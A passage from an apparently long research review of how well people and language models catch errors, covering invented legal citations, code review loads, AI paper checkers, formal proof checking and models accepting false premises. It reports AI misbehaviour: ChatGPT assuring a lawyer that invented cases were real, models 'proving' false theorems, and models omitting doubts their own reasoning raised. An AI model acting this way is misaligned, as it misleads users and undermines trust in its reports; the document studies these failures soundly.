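Anthis and colleagues also varied which tasks the tool failed on. They expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complicated ones, but the average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could be chance. Schneier and Sanders worry that models fail where no person would, and people in this experiment hardly treated such failures as a warning.

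### Invented citations, unread code and unrefereed proofs

Invented citations are the clearest field evidence, because anyone can check whether a source exists. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions made up by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court cases involving material invented by AI. The database listed more than 700 cases by the end of 2025, many of them from people without a lawyer, and has kept growing.

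Scientific reviewers also miss language models' mistakes. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting machine-written text, searched the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. In January 2026 it reported 100 invented citations in 51 of the papers. Several reviewers had read each paper, but reviewers rarely look up references, even though checking one of these would have taken about a minute.

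Neither count gives a catch rate, because the database lists only fabrications that got past whoever filed the document and that a judge or an opponent then found. Nobody knows how many the filers removed beforehand or how many the courts overlooked. The cases do show that people let through errors they were able to detect. People skip dull checks when a document looks complete, which is enough to explain these cases without a theory that humans are blind to machine error.

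Software companies have much better records of who checks what. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The measure was pull requests, proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. By April 2026 the company was close to its target, and AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. The total number of pull requests had tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown only by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to review.

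The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment held steady at around half. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%. If reviewers who comment catch the same share of errors as before, and those who approve without commenting catch none, people at this company now catch about half the share of errors they used to.

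He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later had to undo, and no jump in repairs soon after a change. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, or the code had few errors to begin with. Some faults may also take longer than a couple of weeks to surface, and the paper concludes only that quality didn't suddenly drop. It also found that reviewers didn't check AI-written changes less carefully than others. These changes got slightly more human comments than similar changes by the same developer and took about 20% longer to approve.

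Open-source projects show a milder version of the same pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 developers said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 repositories of AI-related code and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with such a trace. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many coding agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before these tools were in use, to below 30%.

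Mathematics may soon have fewer qualified readers for its output than any other field. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, as it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Assigning two referees to each, the minimum in First Proof, would require 1,444 reports, and on many of the subjects only a handful of people could write one. Many of the manuscripts come with a proof in Lean, which spares the referees much of the work. OpenAI has warned that the results without such a proof could contain errors. Human referees will probably find some of them, but it could take years, and they won't catch errors in manuscripts that nobody reads.

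### What helps people catch more

Quick feedback has one of the largest measured effects. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, it cut the success of the always-wrong model from 48% to 21%. But people most often consult a model because they don't know the answer, and then nobody is there to tell them whether the model was right. A company can supply some feedback by planting known errors in the material and telling the checkers afterwards which ones they missed. Airports do something similar with images of weapons, partly because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear.

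When Shaw and Nave combined feedback with payment, the share of wrong answers that people rejected rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, but their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Payment alone did less in the film quiz, where it raised the share of right answers from 10% to 17% in one experiment, from 11% to 16% in another and from 7% to 14% in a third. People without the model got between 27% and 33% right under the same payments. Few participants could have worked out the colour of a turtle, whatever the payment. The tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but money probably helps most when people have the means to check.

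Software can also make people stop and think. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. Before seeing the draft, participants saw the model's plan for it. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some had to do both. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not make the task more tiring. Doing both was no better and possibly worse. Participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so choosing a design by user ratings would have led to a less effective one.

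Another option is to change what the model writes. When Steyvers and colleagues reworded explanations to sound unsure where the model's internal probabilities were low, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A second model can also search for errors, as CriticGPT did for code reviewers, though people then have to judge its flags as well. None of these measures catches nearly all errors. People who consulted a chatbot that was wrong half the time accepted 58% of its wrong answers, even with payment and immediate feedback.

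## Whether models catch mistakes in human work

One might expect language models to be good at finding mistakes that human reviewers miss, because programs don't tire of long checks or skip dull ones as people do. Late in 2024, news outlets around the world warned that black plastic kitchen utensils contained worrying amounts of a flame retardant. The study behind the warnings contained a calculation error that its authors and referees missed. It gave the product of a safe daily dose of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram and a body weight of 60 kilograms as 42,000 nanograms instead of 420,000. According to a Nature report quoted in USAf's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025), researchers quickly showed that a model could have spotted the error in seconds.

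This demonstration proves less than it seems to, because the researchers already knew that the paper contained an error. A journal editor doesn't know whether a new submission contains one, so she needs to know how many errors a model would miss in an ordinary paper and how much of what it reports would be wrong.

### How a checking system works

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker for published AI papers from several GPT-5 calls. The first call reads the paper and lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, faulty derivations and tables that contradict the text. A second removes apparent false alarms and marks items that could change a result or mislead a typical reader. A smaller model sorts the remaining items by type, and another GPT-5 call suggests a correction where a safe one exists. The instructions exclude opinions on novelty, writing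 and the choice of experiments because checking can't settle them.

With the work split this way, the call that makes the list can include anything slightly suspicious, because a later call will check it again. The later call helps only if it does something new, such as working through a single formula in more detail. If it repeated the same reasoning, it would keep the same false alarms.

The researchers ran the checker on 2,500 papers from two leading machine-learning conferences and a journal. It flagged something in all but 19 of them, averaging 4.7 flags per paper. The researchers then examined all 316 flags in 60 papers by hand and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Someone using the checker would therefore have to dismiss about one flag per paper.

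One confirmed mistake was in a theorem about graphs, which are networks of points joined by arrows. The theorem claimed that a certain way of summarising a graph never gives two different graphs the same summary. Its proof assumed that if two summaries match, the points behind them must match one by one, but the summary pools the points' values without recording which point each value came from. Another paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs instead of about 300,000. The checker couldn't search the web, so it must have learned the right figure in training.

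The human reviewers classed 86 of the 263 mistakes as potentially substantive and the checker classed 76, with 62 in common. The checker's precision of 83.2% may not hold for other papers, because all 60 papers came from those in which it had flagged something potentially substantive. The figure also depends on the judgment of the study's own authors, who knew that the checker had raised each flag. People accept fluent wrong answers quite readily, and they may accept fluent wrong accusations too.

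### Why precision doesn't count the misses

Precision describes the flags and leaves out every error that the checker passed over. The number of errors in the 60 papers depends on the catch rate $c$:

$$\text{errors present} = \frac{\text{errors confirmed}}{c} = \frac{263}{c}$$

The checker's precision would be 83.2% whether it caught 90% of the errors in the papers or only 20%. At 90%, the papers would have contained about 292 errors, of which it missed 29. At 20%, they would have contained about 1,315, of which it missed more than a thousand.

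Bianchi and colleagues estimated the catch rate by planting errors in five of their own papers. They made three copies of each paper with six errors per copy, 90 errors in all, and ran the checker three times on every copy. It caught 60.0% on average. The rate was highest for mathematics (66.7%) and lowest for references to the wrong equation, table or figure (53.8%), but there were so few errors of each type that these differences could be due to chance.

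If the two figures also held for natural errors in all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes (4.7 flags, times 0.832, divided by 0.6). This estimate is rough because natural errors may be harder to find than planted ones. If so, the true number would be higher.

### Tests that count the misses

In *FLAWS*, the test with 713 planted errors, GPT-5 found 39.1% of them within ten guesses. Bianchi's checker scored 21 points higher, but it also used GPT-5, so the choice of model can't explain the gap. Both tests planted errors in machine-learning papers, but the kinds of errors differed, which probably explains part of the gap. Bianchi's team included wrong citations and typing errors in formulas, whereas Xi and colleagues wanted errors that invalidate a central claim and are hard to find. The extra filtering call in Bianchi's system can't explain the gap, because a filter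 only removes flags.

In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, Zhang and Abernethy (2025) tested models on naturally occurring errors in 245 papers whose authors had withdrawn them from an online archive with a note naming the fatal mistake. About half the papers were in mathematics. The researchers excluded mistakes that no reader could find from the manuscript alone, such as a bug in the authors' code. OpenAI's o3 named the error among its five guesses for 48.2% of the papers. Two models estimated its precision at about 29.5%, but no person checked that estimate.

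SPOT, the collection of 91 errors that another team confirmed by hand in 83 papers, also contains natural errors. In the original 2025 test, o3 did best, catching 21.1% of the errors with a precision of 6.1%, and the other models caught almost none. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model on SPOT in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*. They kept only the mathematics and computer science papers with faulty equations or proofs, which left 26 papers and 29 errors. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 16 of the 29 errors (55.2%). The Paper Assistant Tool, which calls the same model many times, caught 26 (89.7%).

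The rise from 21.1% to 89.7% exaggerates the progress. SPOT as a whole includes many errors in images, such as duplicated figures, that Jayaram and colleagues left out. The original grading also required an exact match with the answer key, while the new grading accepted any logically equivalent description of the error. Only the two 2026 scores are directly comparable, and with a sample of just 29 errors, the tool's true rate on such errors could be anywhere from about 74% to 96%.

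Another possible problem is that the tool's last stage can search Google. The errors in SPOT led to public corrections or retractions, so if search was available during the test, the tool could have found an error by finding the notice about it. Zhang and Abernethy had denied their models web access for this reason.

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) also found low scores for two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, leaving the evidence against each error in the paper. For example, an abstract might claim a 2.5-fold speed-up when the results reported 2.25. The models caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for a review, and 22.2% when also told to compare the abstract with the results and the figures with the text.

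When asked only for a review, neither model caught any reversed trend, such as a claim that "accuracy degrades with depth" in a paper whose tables show it improving. Adding the figures lowered the catch rate, and about half of the reviews written without figures described figures anyway. The models' average score for every group of papers, including those the conference had rejected, was between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10, while human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8.

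| Errors | Checker | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planted, from typing errors to advanced mathematics | GPT-5, with a filter | 60.0% |
| Planted, each breaking a central claim | GPT-5, ten guesses | 39.1% |
| Natural, admitted by the authors | o3, five guesses | 48.2% |
| Natural, in equations and proofs | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one call | 55.2% |
| Natural, in equations and proofs | Paper Assistant Tool | 89.7% |
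| Planted contradictions | Two open models, asked for a review | 12.1% |
| Planted contradictions | Two open models, told to verify | 22.2% |

### Why the results differ

A single model's score can change a lot when something other than the model changes, so the table isn't a ranking of models. Several of the studies show how large these changes are.

GPT-5's score in *FLAWS* doubled when it was allowed ten guesses instead of three. The choice of grader can matter even more. When Gemini 2.5 Pro alone judged whether o3 had named the right error in a withdrawn paper, o3 scored 80.4%. When o3 judged its own answers, the score was 50.2%. The published score of 48.2% counts only the cases where both judges agreed. Zhang and Abernethy found that Gemini was often too lenient. In one case it rated it "extremely likely" that an unnumbered equation was equation 13, which the paper's authors had identified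 as wrong.

File format can also change the result. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet received the withdrawn papers as PDFs, it found no errors in 64.9% of them and named the right error in only 11.0%. It named the right error in 24.1% when it received the typesetting code instead. Xi and colleagues replaced the same model with a newer one because it so often reported no errors. Its low scores may reflect its threshold for reporting an error as much as its ability to notice one.

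Computation made the largest difference on SPOT. To check a dense proof, a model has to write out a lot of working, and a single call has limited room for it. Repeating the call helps, but it also multiplies the false alarms. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten problems per call and has a 10% chance of including the critical one. After ten calls, someone has to read about 100 complaints to find, on average, one valid critical error. If the calls are independent, the chance that the list includes the error at least once is

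$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{10} \approx 65\%$$

so more than a third of the time, the reader would go through all 100 complaints for nothing.

The Paper Assistant Tool tries to avoid this by dividing the paper into sections and giving the difficult ones more computation. Separate model calls examine each section with the whole paper as context, and a final call merges their reports and removes duplicates and invented references. In a functional analysis paper, the single call accepted a false claim about a class of maps, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

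Differences in instructions and difficulty can't fully explain Alharbi's low scores. The contradictions were easier to verify than a proof, and the models still missed most of them when told exactly what to compare. The main reason is probably the age of the models, which were both well over a year old by August 2026. Alharbi shows that some models are poor checkers, but gives little idea of what current ones can do.

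### The papers that human reviewers had checked

Few of these tests include people, so most can't show whether models catch errors that human reviewers miss. For an October 2026 preprint, *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave 15 models the three doctored papers that 607 BMJ reviewers had checked in the experiment by Schroter and colleagues. According to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, the reviewers had found 27% of the planted errors. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96%, and the weakest model found more than half.

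The doctored papers were years old, so the models' training data might have included them or discussions of their errors. The team therefore planted the same kinds of errors in 58 trials from 2026, most of them published after the models' training had ended. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the originals. Opus 5.5 caught 99% of these errors. The models' average time per review ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes.

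These scores are far above those in the table, probably partly because of the kind of errors involved. The errors fell into 14 types, according to a Russian news report, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026). Reports of clinical trials follow a strict format, and guidelines specify what they should contain. A checker that knows the guidelines can check item by item whether, for instance, patients were assigned at random or an ethics committee approved the trial. No such list exists for a proof or a new algorithm. The models were also newer than any in the table, which may be another reason for the higher scores.

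The comparison is unfair to the human reviewers in some ways. Nobody had asked them to list every error, and some, like Greenhalgh, may have stopped once they had enough to reject a paper. Nihar Shah, who worked on *FLAWS*, pointed out to *Science* that a model won't stop looking. Some of the guidelines the models were trained on were also not yet in common use when the reviewers read the papers. Even so, the original BMJ results indicated that stopping early can't account for all of the misses.

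The scoring also warrants some caution because Anthropic makes both the winning model and the two models that scored the reviews, Fable 5 and Opus 5. Гоменюк reports that these two compared each review with a fixed answer key without being told who had written it. Blind scoring makes outright favouritism less likely, but the two models may still accept a related model's wording as a match more readily.

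The models also reported problems in 14% to 29% of cases where nobody had planted any. If Opus 5.5 falls within that range, its sensitivity ($d'$) on the 2026 trials was between about 2.9 and 3.4, so it wasn't catching errors just by flagging everything. (The better of the two doctors in *MEDEC* had a $d'$ of about 1.7, on a different task.) Some of the models' apparent false alarms may have been correct. Their most common objection to unaltered papers from leading medical journals was that the conclusions went further than the results. Whether this counts as an error is partly a matter of judgement, and experts would have to read the complaints to say how many were justified.

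A fairer test would give people the same instructions, the current guidelines and a whole afternoon. They would surely find more than 27%, but 99% seems very unlikely, given that a short training course barely changed the BMJ reviewers' scores.

Models catch more errors than they did in 2023, when GPT-4 struggled to find errors in 13 short papers. The speed of improvement is harder to measure because almost every study used different papers and graders. The most direct comparison is in the October preprint, where models taking the same test scored from 53% to 99%. But those models differ in size and price as well as age, so the range doesn't measure progress over time.

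### Errors that authors confirmed

Tests on planted errors and old retractions leave some doubt about how useful models are on new work. Google tested its Paper Assistant Tool on over 4,700 papers that authors were about to submit to the conferences STOC (theoretical computer science) and ICML (machine learning). Authors received the reviews before the deadline and were free to use or ignore them.

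In a survey afterwards, 11.6% of the 124 STOC authors who replied and 35.4% of the 733 ICML authors said the tool had found a significant theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) quotes one author describing an "embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months". The bug made the proof entirely incorrect, and fixing it required changing or adding seven or eight pages.

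Fewer than one in five authors replied, and those with a notable result to report may have been more likely to do so. But even if the tool found no such error for anyone who didn't reply, it found one in nearly 6% of the submissions. Authors know their own proofs better than any referee, and have good reason not to admit to mistakes they didn't make. The survey is therefore good evidence that the tool found errors people had missed, though it doesn't show what the tool itself missed.

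Only 55.8% of the STOC authors and 64.8% of the ICML authors found the feedback mostly or entirely factual. The developers acknowledge that the tool sometimes marks a correct proof as wrong. According to Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, the authors easily filtered out the tool's mistakes because they were experts on their own papers. An overworked referee would find this harder to do for someone else's paper.

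### Turning proofs into code

Mathematicians can avoid having to judge a model's error reports by translating a proof into Lean or a similar language, a process called formalisation. Human authors leave out steps they expect readers to fill in, and an experienced reader may pass over a gap without noticing that it can't be filled. Lean accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the definitions and the steps before it. The translator therefore has to supply every missing argument, and an error shows up as a step that nobody can complete.

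Formalisation exposed errors in published work well before language models could do much of it. In 2023 Terence Tao found a small mistake in one of his own papers while translating it into Lean. The following year Kevin Buzzard, who leads an effort to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, described how his collaborators had found a false lemma in a 1960s paper that later work relied on. In both cases the mathematicians could repair the argument. This is fairly typical, and it suggests that experts are often right about which theorems are true even when a written proof contains an error.

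Formalising a proof used to take experts months or years. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* describes how Gauss, a system from the start-up Math, Inc., formalised two proofs by Maryna Viazovska about packing spheres as tightly as possible, in 8 and in 24 dimensions. A group of mathematicians had been formalising the 8-dimensional proof by hand, and Math, Inc. had seen parts of their project. For the 24-dimensional proof, the company gave Gauss only the published paper. Gauss turned it into about 120,000 lines of Lean, which have since passed verification.

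In this arrangement the model writes the translation and Lean, an ordinary program, checks it. Lean won't accept an invalid step, however convincingly the model explains it. But a failed translation doesn't show that the proof is wrong, because the model may not have been good enough or Lean may lack the necessary definitions, which are still missing in many areas of mathematics, according to Scientific American. Treating every failed translation as a sign of an error would produce many false alarms.

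A successful translation can also hide an error in the original. Systems like Gauss can correct minor mistakes as they go, so the finished code may contain a sound proof even though the paper's argument was faulty. The code still shows that the theorem is true, but anyone checking whether the paper is correct has to look for where the code departs from it, as Anders Hansen's team did with the Navier–Stokes solution.

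### Old flaws in widely used software

A claimed fault in a program is often easier to verify than one in a paper, because the report can include a test that triggers it. In early 2026 Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to examine nearly 6,000 files of the Firefox browser's code and sent 112 reports to Mozilla, its developer. Mozilla classified 22 as security flaws, 14 of them high-severity, and the other 90 as ordinary bugs, most of which it had fixed by March. Nearly every report therefore described a real fault. But the reports came with tests, so most of the model's unsupported claims had been filtered out before Mozilla saw the list.

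Some of the faults models find are old enough to have passed many human reviews. OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, fixed 12 security flaws in a January 2026 release. The security start-up AISLE had found all 12 with its AI system, and a few dated from around 2000. In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful auditing. Contractors reviewed 198 of that model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Most of this information comes from companies promoting their own products, but the maintainers fixed the flaws, which independently confirms that they existed.

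Many maintainers have had a worse experience. More than 15% of the security reports sent to curl, a program that transfers data for many other programs, used to describe real flaws. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, so the developers went from reading fewer than seven reports for each real flaw to reading more than twenty. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, put much of the blame on people who submitted chatbot-written reports without checking them. In January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

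Stenberg thinks the tools can be useful. In autumn 2025 his project made about 50 corrections based on a list that one researcher had compiled with AI tools. That researcher knew how to choose and run the tools, whereas the senders of the bad reports left all the checking to the maintainers. How much work false alarms create for maintainers depends heavily on who filters them. Even after filtering, somebody still has to fix the real flaws. When Anthropic announced the Mythos results, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed.

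None of these projects can show what share of faults the models catch, because nobody knows how many remain in the code. A model that finds a 27-year-old flaw has caught something people missed, but it may have overlooked many others.

### Repeating the work, and knowing what the authors knew

Models can now repeat parts of the research in a paper as well as read it. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes how Sebastian Pios, a chemist in Hangzhou, used an AI model to predict boiling points and found that its predictions kept differing from the values in a standard reference database. He assumed that the model was wrong until he checked the original papers himself and found that the database had carried over inaccurate measurements, some from century-old studies.

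A model's failure to match a paper's result is weaker evidence of an error when the method leaves room for choice. In a project at SAI Labs, agents (models that can run programs and carry out a series of steps) extracted the main claims from 168 papers accepted at ICML and reran experiments where possible. Of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than two claims in 34, and more than 80% of the claims in eight. Some of these papers may be badly wrong, but missing files or mistakes by the agents could also cause these failures.

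*Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, a study of agents repeating published work in astronomy, illustrates how hard it is to tell whether models catch mistakes in human work. According to the Russian-language summary *ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье, выполнить расчёты* (2026), the researchers decided in advance on 12 ways to analyse one dataset. They varied, for instance, which stars to include and whether to apply a small correction to the measurements used to calculate distances. The resulting estimates of a length ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years). The published value was about 2.70, and only one of the 12 analyses matched it.

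The paper stated the correction and the agents could read it, but they didn't recognise that it explained the difference until they had run the analysis and seen its effect. The researchers also examined 13 papers from Nature and found that 11 were ambiguous about some step of the method or its interpretation. Specialists often resolve such ambiguities by experience and convention, without writing the answer down. A model that doesn't know the convention may report a sound paper as wrong, or pass a faulty paper because it reproduced the published number by luck.

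Some complaints are about contested choices rather than errors. In *The Coming Replication Revolution*, Pielke describes how an anonymous auditor used AI tools to examine 138 papers by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, whose estimates of inequality support the case for a wealth tax. The auditor listed 147 serious problems, classing 94 as contested choices and 53 as defects, and concluded that none overturned a paper's core result, although the size of the headline figures often changed. Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job". The auditor published neither the code nor the data, so outsiders can't easily tell how many of the 53 defects are real.

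Models now catch many errors that human reviewers missed, most clearly wrong formulas and sums, gaps in proofs, standard flaws in clinical trial design, and code faults that a test can trigger. The evidence for these errors is in the document or program itself, and someone can confirm them without relying on the model's word. A manuscript may contain no evidence of unreliable raw data or of a bug in unreleased code. Models are also less dependable when checking requires knowing a field's unwritten habits or, as in the AAAI test, judging whether a result matters. The older models that Alharbi tested were weak on figures, and it is not yet clear how much newer ones have improved.

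## Whether models correct the person they are talking to

The models that reviewed doctored clinical trials were told to look for errors. People chatting with a model rarely give such instructions. Someone who asks why a certain vitamin cures colds wants an explanation. If the vitamin doesn't cure colds, the model has to detect a mistake that nobody asked it to look for, and then contradict the user. A model that doesn't correct the mistake may have missed it, or may have detected it without pointing it out.

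### With and without a request to check

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, planted flaws in 1,200 mathematics problems. In one, a library has 50 books, of which half are English and 10% German, but a later sentence puts the German share at 20%. Fifteen models attempted each problem twice, once as it stood and once with an instruction to check the premises for errors. These are the shares of flaws that five of them pointed out:

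| Model | Not told to check | Told to check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |

The models could evidently find many of the flaws that they let pass. But the instruction probably also made them readier to object, and none of the study's four measures is a false alarm rate. The gap also doesn't show whether a model hadn't looked for flaws or had noticed them and not mentioned them. On the easiest problems, o4-mini wrote more than twice as much when there was a flaw, although it hardly ever mentioned one, which may be a sign that it had noticed. Li and colleagues say that some reasoning models caught inconsistencies in their working but left them out of the answer.

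Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, worded each of about 13,000 claims in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations supporting the claim. Reasoning models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims overall, and 37% to 70% with the strongest wording. The researchers then read 240 replies in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them the model's working expressed doubt, and in 43% the model had picked out supporting evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts.

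The models may have expressed doubt about true claims as often as about false ones, so doubt in their reasoning doesn't prove that they detected an error. The most strongly worded prompt also asks for a one-sided article, which a human ghostwriter might write without believing it. Still, many of these replies sounded more confident than the reasoning behind them.

Models seem not to notice other mistakes at all. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models on real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions rest on a false assumption. Given one sound and one faulty question, the best model would rate the faulty one as more doubtful about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reluctance to object can't explain this result, because the researchers asked the models directly whether the questions were sound. However,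 at least one of the five models was small and old, and larger models may know more of the relevant facts.

A model may detect a false premise in a question and still answer incorrectly. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 78% of the false premises in questions about the news but answered only 46% of those questions correctly. GPT-5 detected 36% and answered 19% correctly.

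### False theorems offered for proof

Mathematics allows a stricter test, because a false statement has no valid proof. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) turned 504 problems from 2025 competitions into requests to prove plausible but false statements. One original problem was to find the difference between the largest and smallest possible area of a hexagon, and the altered version was to prove that the difference is 40, which is wrong. GPT-5 did best of ten models but still "proved" 29.0% of the false statements, while DeepSeek-V3.1 "proved" 70.2%.

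Lack of skill explains part of this. On problems that require a full proof, GPT-5 accepted the false version 47.7% of the time when it couldn't solve the original, and 21.5% of the time when it could. In the second case, it presumably knew enough mathematics to see the mistake.

Telling the models to check the statement first helped, cutting DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by 34.1 points. Most of the improvement came from models that solved the intended problem without mentioning that they had changed it. The mathematics in such a reply is correct, but a user who skims it may still believe the false theorem.

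The best measurement from 2026 comes from MathArena, a testing platform described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). Its researchers took 87 statements from the abstracts of papers that appeared between February and April and changed them to make them false. A model passes if it calls the altered statement false or says it can't prove the statement. The last column shows how the same models did on sound research questions taken from similar abstracts.

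| Model | False statements it did not "prove" | Sound questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.7% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 14.2% | 59.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 13.7% | 56.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5% | 58.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well on the sound questions, yet GPT-5.4 resisted more than twice as many false statements, so mathematical skill can't be the only factor. The improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 also suggests that developers can reduce the problem considerably from one version to the next.

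A model that refused to prove anything would score 100% on this test, because none of the statements in it are true. GPT-5.5 evidently doesn't refuse every proof, since it scored 98.2% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad, though those problems are easier than research problems. Developers have since released newer models.

### Why models go along with mistakes

Both groups of mathematicians call this behaviour sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. The effect of wording supports this interpretation. A model that only lacked the knowledge to spot a false claim should accept it about equally often however forcefully the user states it. Models accept false claims more often when the user states them more forcefully, much as people defer to a confident model.

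*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) provides more direct evidence because the researchers changed the models themselves. After they trained models on replies rewritten to sound caring, the models were more likely to endorse users' false beliefs. The rewriting instructions required every factual detail to stay the same, so the training wasn't meant to teach the models anything false. But the instructions also asked for replies that validated the user's feelings, and a model trained on those replies could easily start validating the user's factual claims too.

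Sycophancy doesn't explain all of these errors. Petrov and colleagues also set up conversations in which the false theorem seemed to come from the model itself. The rate of false proofs rose by as much as 15.6 points, when it should have fallen if models were only deferring to the user's opinion. The "yes" bias in the early grammar tests also appeared where no user had expressed an opinion. Models may simply tend to carry out the task they are given, including a request to prove something.

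*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) fits this explanation. If a calculation needs a price and the user hasn't given one, the model points this out, but if the user supplies an invented price, the model uses it without comment. It seems to check whether it has enough information to produce an answer, but not whether that information is true. This case is fairly harmless, since people who state a price usually know it, and questioning every figure would be very annoying.

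### When the user says "I believe that"

A study published in Nature Machine Intelligence in November 2025 seems at first to show that models fail to correct false beliefs. The study, which extends *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), put 13,000 questions to 24 models. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Nature Asia, 2025) reports that the newer models, from GPT-4o onwards, correctly judged 91.1% of true statements and 91.5% of false ones when asked to verify them. They did much worse when a user expressed a false belief in the first person. *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% for true beliefs to 64.4% for false ones, and DeepSeek R1's from over 90% to 14.4%.

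The user says "I believe that" followed by a statement, and then asks "Do I believe that?" The right answer is yes, even if the statement is false. Models often lost marks because they corrected the statement instead of answering the question. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* mistakenly reports the opposite, that the models failed to correct the false beliefs.

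A model asked whether someone believes something should answer about the belief rather than whether it is true. Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School makes the same distinction in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, and recommends that a model first register what the speaker thinks and then, if appropriate, check it. A psychiatrist's assistant that can't record a patient's delusion has a serious fault, but it isn't reluctance to contradict. The newer models were 95% accurate on false beliefs introduced with "Mary believes that" and 62.6% accurate on those introduced with "I believe that", so they could attribute a false belief to someone but had most trouble when that person was the user.

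These results are compatible with the ones about sycophancy. The belief questions present a false statement with little else to respond to, while the theorem tests present one as part of a task. A model may therefore object to a false statement on its own and still build on the same statement when a request takes it for granted.

### Told to expect six errors

Users can also be wrong about the text they want checked. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages from learners' essays and varied what the request said about the number of errors. In one passage, the human annotator found four errors. When asked whether the passage contained any errors, GPT-4o found one, "theirselves" for "themselves". When told that it contained exactly six, GPT-4o listed "theirselves" and five others that Yang judged to be unsupported.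 Four of those concerned spaces before punctuation marks, and one concerned the article "a" before "depression". GPT-4o still missed the other three errors the annotator had found.

(The spaces may not be pure invention. The public files of these essays put a space before each punctuation mark, and another model complained about spacing without any prompting. Either way, the annotator hadn't counted them as errors.)

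The passage shows what can go wrong when researchers measure catch rates by counting. Some tests compare only the number of errors a model lists, $\hat{N}$, with the number in the answer key, $N$, and compute

$$\text{catch rate by counting} = \frac{\min(\hat{N}, N)}{N}$$

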